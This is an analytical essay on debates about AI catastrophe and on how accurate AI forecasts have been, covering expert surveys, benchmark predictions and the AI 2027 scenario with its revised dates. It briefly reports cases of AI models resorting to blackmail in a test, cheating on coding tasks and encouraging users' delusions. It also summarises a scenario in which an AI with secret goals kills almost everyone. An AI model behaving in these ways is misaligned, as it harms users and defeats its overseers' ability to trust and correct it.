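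Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about today's weaker systems, and don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives AI strange drives that only partly overlap with what its makers want. Yet millions of people use AI every day, and it rarely if ever plots against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this proves little, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make language models behave well, and afterwards held that their theory had always allowed for it.

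Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing AI in an online appendix, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues object that these are human vices, not alien ones, and that they are rare. This is a good objection to the word "alien", but a machine with human vices and superhuman power would still be dangerous.

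Such cases count as evidence for the theory of strange drives only if the two authors would have become less confident in it without them. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being right, and thinks cases like these had an 80% chance of turning up by now if it is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Finding them raises the theory's probability to 67%, but finding none would have lowered it to 25%. The figures are invented, but whenever finding such cases would raise the probability, finding none must lower it. People who count bad behaviour by AI as support for their view must accept years of good behaviour as at least some evidence against it, though it can be weaker evidence because companies train for it.

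A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Barnett and colleagues' insistence that only empirical evidence counts, which Yudkowsky had criticized years earlier as "logical rudeness". This objection is weak because a theoretical argument about machines still needs some link to how machines behave. A LessWrong commenter gave a better reply, comparing waiting for superintelligence to test the theory to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". The commenter said it would be reassuring beforehand if progress needed even more computing power than the current trend, or if AI methods improved more slowly even as companies used increasingly capable coding software. Both are observable, so evidence could weaken at least this version of the warning before superintelligence is built.

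Barnett and colleagues' optimism has a similar problem. They expect developers to find and fix dangers gradually, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because AI will pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful. The record so far supports them, but it comes entirely from systems too weak to defeat their makers, and the dispute is about what happens once systems are strong enough to do so.

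### What believers should concede

In October 2025 a LessWrong post argued that history's "doomers" had often been right. People who warned against new inventions and customs feared losing things they valued, and many of those things did disappear. People no longer recite poetry or sing together for entertainment as they once did.

Several readers who share much of the author's outlook were unconvinced. One replied that picking out successful warnings proves as little as picking out failures, and that sceptics claim only that people overestimate new threats. Testing that claim would take an unbiased sample. Another thought the post had retreated from extinction to moral decline, a much weaker claim. This criticism is fair, because a warning is much easier to vindicate if any loss counts as doom. A third reader accused the sceptics of a similar retreat, saying they encourage the impression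 that doomsayers are always wrong and then defend only the milder claim about bias. James Lewis did make the stronger claim, writing that past panics had all "proven to be wrong".

A few months earlier, Smith (2025), a long-standing member of the same community, had proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that if January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", its members should pause and question their focus on doom. Smith, who co-founded an organization that taught reasoning skills to many people in the field, compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. He thinks the danger is real, but suspects that some people project private distress onto it, so that disaster always seems to be getting closer. He also pointed out that if the events in AI 2027 did not happen, believers could say that the warning had worked. He wanted them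 to state beforehand how they would tell whether it had worked or they had been wrong.

The most common objection was that he had picked the wrong year. One commenter wrote that most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of their forecasts. Others added that a delay is weak evidence about how dangerous the machines will be when they arrive. But the first commenter agreed that the shortest forecasts get the most attention, and expected many people to believe that experts had confidently predicted AGI within a few years. Those people will feel misled in 2028, even if the experts' actual probabilities were sound.

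Smith admitted that he could not define "basically like it does today", which would make his test hard to apply. AI has already improved so much since June 2025 that believers could easily say the condition has not been met. Some people who replied were more exact. One suggested 2032 or 2034 as a better time to reconsider, because he expected growth in computing power to slow by about 2030. Another said he would become much more sceptical of superintelligence if progress was still stalled in 2035. The crying-wolf essay had already set a similar deadline. It said that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has emerged by early 2035, it will be fair to say that the people warning about AI risk cried wolf.

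## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Both sides of this dispute quote individual forecasts that suit them, but several groups have collected many forecasts and compared them with what happened. The dates that early enthusiasts gave for human-level AI were far too early. Since about 2021, people forecasting what AI systems would be able to do within a few years have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who had the best records on other subjects, have often been furthest off. Forecasts about jobs and politics have a mixed record, and there is almost no record for forecasts of catastrophe.

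### Dates for human-level AI

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI*, an early large study of predicted dates for human-level AI. Of 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave such a date, and more than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from those that had already failed, which suggests that knowing about AI gave people little insight into when it would match humans. However, the sample was biased because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to publish a date. Armstrong and Sotala also often had to turn a vague statement into a single year.

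Muehlhauser's 2016 review also drew heavily on a few groups. About 70% of the forecasts he plotted came from three: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect for some time afterwards. The 1972 survey he reproduced is better evidence of what the field believed, because it covered people with a range of views. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, fifty years after the survey, so about three in five of the 67 respondents were too early. The 42% who expected it to take more than fifty years can still be right.

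AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys, has since questioned far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023 with those from 738 in 2022 and with an earlier survey in 2016. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

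The wait these researchers expected for human-level AI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, contrary to critics' occasional joke that it is always twenty years away. Most of the change came between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. But researchers in the later surveys expected 15 of the 18 narrower tasks covered in 2016 to take longer than the 2016 group had thought.

The forecast dates depend on how the question is worded and how the answers are analysed. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 2023 answer was 2116, about 70 years after the date for every task. The two dates should be close together, since occupations consist of tasks. Researchers asked to name the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked to give the chance for certain fixed years gave answers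 that implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the headline years depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

Nobody can say yet whether the median forecast of 2047 is right. The surveys so far are better evidence of how expert opinion changed than of how accurate it was.

### Test scores

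Forecasts are much easier to judge when they predict scores on a *benchmark*, a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned such forecasts from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. One benchmark was MATH, which uses problems from school mathematics competitions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, report that the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. That month Google announced a model that scored 50.3%.

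Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023, each a range of possible scores. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his range, and the result for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, landed at the 66th, both close to the middle. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, he and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters were still too low by the widest margin. In the first year, Hypermind's forecasters also made one error in the other direction, overestimating how quickly AI would become resistant to images designed to fool it. These contests covered only a few benchmarks over two years, which is too little to measure anyone's calibration well.

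The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a larger test, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about world politics. By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

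The best-known question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. AI also did better than most participants expected on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

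If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' estimates about 1 in 500. But all four resulted from better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters were more surprised than the experts, despite having better general forecasting records.

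These forecasters did not underrate new technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The experts' median forecast was 600,000 tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 10,000. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change. That assumption did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that move slowly. Expecting little change works well on most subjects, but it led to poor forecasts about AI.

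Participants described weaknesses in the tournament in comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One wrote that they had apparently been counted as a superforecaster by mistake, and that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. A biology expert had copied the prevailing forecast on AI questions. Another participant thought most of those worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest some of the AI forecasts were made with little thought.

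### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom had heard about the survey on X or through a newsletter. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If sceptics are right that people with such views exaggerate AI progress, these participants' forecasts should have been too high.

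| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (problems from hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
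| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters' benchmark predictions were good on the whole. Of the five benchmarks, they clearly overestimated one, underestimated two, and were almost exactly right on one that consists of machine-learning research problems. About two-thirds of the forecasters had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The forecasters greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

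The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, helped design the survey. Its staff did well, with two coming 10th and 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how each question had turned out, though he left himself off the leaderboard. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they have since revised that figure to about 75%.

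In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland wrote that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the participants' median. The survey offers little support for that inference. Participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. One year of scores cannot settle which group is right, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are a poor sign of what AI can do at work.

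### The mathematics that nobody expected so soon

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that puts monthly questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the first forecasts, from 339 experts. The great majority predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

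On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

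The panel's 60% forecast was not a mistake in itself, because AI solved the problem in 2026, before the 2040 date. Other forecasts look much worse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, 28 years too late. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers advice group 80,000 Hours and has argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, had himself put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

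Todd is also a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected. AI had reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a hard programming benchmark he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that three quarters of superforecasters predicted 60% or less on that benchmark for 2030.

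Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also misread the early benchmark scores. When a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as a gain of two points. Todd chose which of his forecasts to discuss, but the comparisons with the rest of the panel don't depend on his wording or memory.

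The panel was still underestimating the pace of AI progress in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Forecasters predicted what METR's measure of task length would reach by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

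In the same round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts thought AGI somewhat less likely than not by 2050. Their AGI date may prove right even though their short-term forecasts were too slow. But a panel that keeps underestimating progress over the next year or two has at least some reason to suspect that its longer forecasts are also too slow.

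### Revenue, everyday use and jobs

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast. The three companies in the AI Digest survey went from roughly $6.4 billion of annualized revenue to $30.4 billion in one year. Many participants had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before. Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a rare exception, predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which he now thinks may be too high.

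Everyday use of AI has also exceeded the panel's forecasts, though by a smaller margin. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. This comparison covers only one quantity, measured once, and AI can assist with a task without saving much time.

Forecasts that AI will replace workers have done much worse. Of the four failures on AI Forecast Ledger, three were about how quickly AI would take over people's work: Hinton's on radiologists, Amodei's on code, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site's only success, a prediction of Olympiad gold by 2025, was about performance on a test. But five forecasts are far too few to establish a success rate, and the site picks the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than most.

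Large panels have been more cautious about jobs than these executives and scientists, and so far more accurate. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Forecasts of smaller effects are harder to score. In several countries, young people's employment has fallen in occupations where AI is most useful, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. They might therefore also disagree about whether a forecast that AI would reduce hiring of young people was right.

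### Politics and deals

The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded by 2026, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate was 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits (State of AI Report, 2026).

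Many of the predictions concerned unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so a success rate near one half is better than it sounds. The authors give no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. They also grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

The State of AI Report's predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 63% on research, counting partial hits as half. They scored 38% on both geopolitics and investment, though with only four predictions in each. The misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this as a miss after a year, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.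 One of its worst recent misses was a sceptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would dwindle for lack of useful products.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write out their reasoning as notes to themselves, and a boom in AI assistants. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. He now says that the propaganda was less serious than he feared, and the internet did not divide in this way. Nardo argues that people with good records on AI earned them by extending trends in computing power and test scores, and that this method does not help predict what voters or presidents will do.

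*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". An independent scorecard, compiled by one person at the essay's second anniversary, covered eight of its main predictions. It rated three as on track, including rapid growth in computing power and a huge rise in investment. Two were still open, including AGI by 2027, and another two were too early to judge. The clear failure was the prediction that freely available models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. By mid-2026, the best freely available Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. A lead of a few months arguably still matters, but the failed prediction was important to Aschenbrenner's argument for treating AI companies' secrets as a matter of national security.

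### Limits that AI passed

Sceptics have made failed predictions too, usually about something they said AI could not do. No collection of these predictions seems to be as large as the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, so the examples below may not be typical.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, however large, would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains something so obvious. Within about a year chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun's broader view, that text alone is a poor way to learn about the physical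 world, may still be right.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The Riemann hypothesis was solved sixteen months later. Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is hard to score because it gives no date or test result that would show he was wrong. Marc Andreessen's objection to undated warnings applies equally to undated claims about AI's limits. AI has improved enormously since the essay, but it still states falsehoods with confidence, which was one of Marcus's main complaints.

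Sceptics have often been right about dates, however. For example, Marcus was right to doubt Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. People who bet against executives' most confident predictions for the next year would usually have won, but they would have lost many of the same bets if the deadlines had been a little later. Todd estimates that developments the heads of AI companies expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

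### Which kinds of forecast go wrong

A popular summary of this record is that people underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate how much anyone will use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly says that models become more *impressive* at the pace predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more *useful* at the pace predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support him, except on revenue.

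| What people forecast | How the forecasts turned out |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Mostly too low; about right among AI enthusiasts in 2025 |
| Famous mathematical problems | Far too low |
| Revenue | Too low, by about half in 2025 |
| Use at work | Slightly too low in one large panel |
| Replacement of workers | Too early from prominent individuals; about right from large panels |
| Politics and culture | Often wrong |
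| Human-level AI | Much too early in the 1950s and 1960s; most recent dates are not yet due |

The first half of the popular summary is largely accurate. The second half is wrong about adoption as a whole, since panels underestimated both revenue and use at work. But people have overestimated how soon AI would replace whole occupations. An occupation includes many tasks that no benchmark covers, as radiologists found, and a company can spend heavily on software that helps its staff without dismissing any of them.

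The direction of the error has also varied with the forecaster. Executives and famous scientists, who make most of the predictions that appear in the press, have tended to expect advances too early. Large panels get less attention and have tended to expect them too late. A critic who collects headlines will therefore conclude that people exaggerate AI progress, while someone who reads the panels' results will conclude that people underestimate it.

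Another reason for caution about the benchmark results is that scores on popular benchmarks may rise faster than AI's general ability. Researchers usually design a benchmark to be hard for current models, and companies then work to improve their scores on it. This cannot explain the new proofs in mathematics, however, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

### Catastrophe

Almost none of this evidence concerns disasters. Most forecasts of extinction or loss of control are for dates still years away, and people might not survive to score one that came true.

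The few forecasts about lesser dangers have erred in both directions. Kokotajlo expected more harm from AI propaganda than there has been. Participants in the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. It did, because its models had become able to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. The participants were better at anticipating higher ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, to which they gave chances of 60% and 65%. These ratings describe what a model could help someone do, so a higher one does not mean that anyone has been harmed.

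So far, accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions has not shown whose views on extinction to trust, although that was one hope behind the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. But 38 questions is a small sample, and many had nothing to do with AI, so a link could still emerge when the next large group of questions falls due in 2030. One of those is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

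## The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

Almost no forecasts of AI catastrophe can be scored, so all sides argue about AI 2027, which was published on 3 April 2025 and gave unusually exact dates. Although 2027 has not begun, critics have already declared the forecast a failure, and its authors have moved their dates later and then earlier again.

### What the authors published

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. During 2027 its AI takes over the company's programming and then its research, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown"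 ending, people keep control of the AI, but a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. It presents its story as a "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal, so it is fair to judge it as a forecast. It also states that the story shows only one of many possible futures.

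Nobody on the AI 2027 team thought the scenario's events were more likely than not to happen by 2027. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, explained this on the day of publication in *Introducing AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the project, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it "would be annoying". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a technical supplement, gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than an AI company's engineers and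 far more cheaply. Two of the three forecasts had ranges that extended past 2050.

AI 2027's dates may be too early even for a most likely case because of how the scenario was written. It was written one period at a time, each based on what would probably follow the last. One reader pointed out that this method underestimates the total time, because a stage of a project can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. Adding up the most likely length of each stage gives ten months, but the most likely total is eighteen months, and the chance of finishing in ten is 0.6%.

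Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and Vice President Vance mentioned the scenario publicly. Many visitors probably remembered the year in the title better than the median forecasts in the supplement.

### The model behind the date

A computational physicist had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading, so in mid-2025 he examined the code behind its superhuman coder forecast. The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate. In one version, which the forecasters gave about a 40% chance, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite task length before the end of 2029.

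That happens wherever the curve starts. Someone reran the simulation starting with AI that could do tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. One possible answer is that the model stops using the curve long before it becomes infinite. But the physicist found little in the forecast's reasoning to support this curve over others. He fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well, but one predicted infinite task lengths by 2030 and the other predicted task lengths of a few months.

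He also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. The authors' preferred method began by fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen instead of the fit. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, checked the critique for errors, accepted several points and promised corrections. In December 2025 the authors added a notice to the AI 2027 supplement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

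The critique convincingly shows that the model gave the date 2027 much less support than its charts suggested. The physicist did not propose another date, and the critique is not evidence for one. As an informed guess, 2027 could still be right even though the calculation published with it was bad.

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called AI 2027 a "marketing project" meant to make disaster seem inevitable and so justify licences and limits on computing power. It cited an estimate that complying with existing AI rules would cost American businesses between $4 billion and $177 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. Its main argument about the technology was that research in every field eventually gets harder. As computing power grows, AI solves the easier problems first, and the magazine claimed that AI had probably reached the hard ones and that "progress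 is slowing, not accelerating". This was also a forecast, and so far it has been a poor one. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025.

### "Officially" postponed

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his date was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who had already called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", objected that AI 2027 still had that year in its title.

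Gary Marcus announced that the scenario had "officially" been postponed. In the spring he had called it a work of fiction and written that the future would almost certainly not go as described. He now added that Kokotajlo agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. Marcus also said that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around a fantasy.

Krishnan had a good point about the title, because readers who know only a forecast's name should not come away with a date that its authors think is probably too early. On 22 November the authors added a note to the front page that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Alexander had said the same in April, and Kokotajlo had told the columnist Ross Douthat soon after publication that his guess was 2028. But few readers of a dramatic story look up its authors' blogs. In a comment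 on the sceptical post *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lifland conceded that the team could have presented its uncertainty better.

Marcus claimed more than the evidence supported. One author's median forecast had moved from 2028 to about 2030, which makes 2027 less likely but does not rule it out. The scenario had also shaped policy less than he claimed, since the administration's AI Action Plan did not mention AGI. He also predicted that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which cannot be checked until January 2029.

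Others who expected AGI fairly soon had also moved their dates that year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* says its author had thought AI might be able to do eight-hour programming tasks by then. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, so he now considered AGI before 2029 substantially less likely.

### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction they calculated a multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. In the story, for example, the leading company's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October. The rise took a little under three months in the story and about six in reality, and they gave it a multiplier of 44%.

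| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rival | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which grew almost as fast as in the story. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave computing power too much weight, because the main uncertainty is what AI can do with it. They averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66%, and reported roughly 65%.

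Their choice of the 65% average over the 84% median made a difference of about a year. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that speed, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, they would run from about May 2027 to the middle of 2028. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and adjusting for this gave them a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. They chose the average that made their own forecast look worse, which counts in their favour.

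Some individual scores are less solid than the average suggests. METR's task lengths grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the scenario's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph that the physicist had criticized. The score for uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, was just 17%. One blogger considered uplift the most important part of the forecast and took the score as a sign that the scenario was far behind schedule. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, and that uplift had since grown about as fast as they expected. They acknowledged that nobody can observe uplift directly, so their estimates were educated guesses.

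By July 2026 the authors had revised the overall figure to about 75%. Revenue had continued to grow faster than in the story, and company valuations had roughly caught up with it.

One reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading pointed out that it leaves out the most alarming part of the scenario, in which the AI secretly has goals its makers never intended. Nobody can grade that from revenue or test scores. A perfect score for 2025 would therefore be very weak evidence about extinction, though it would be good evidence about the pace of AI progress.

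### The dates move earlier

Three revisions followed in 2026, all to earlier dates. The first two concerned what the authors call the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
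| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's results, and METR had improved its test. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore cut their estimates of how long task lengths take to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If task lengths double every four months, that reduction alone brings his date forward by about six months.

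The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added a method that relies less on METR's tests. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would make programming 20 times as fast. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the normal speed. He thought it doubled every five months, so this would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

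The calculation is easy to check, but the starting figure is doubtful. Anthropic's employees had estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, while a METR study had found an improvement of only 4 to 20%, which METR thought was too low. If the true figure was 20%, the same method gives May 2029. The authors' full ranges were much wider. Lifland put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after October 2070. The authors also estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

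Forecasters outside the team had similar trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR made predictions for the whole year. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions about software already felt much too conservative.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision depended mostly on one investigation. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models free of charge.

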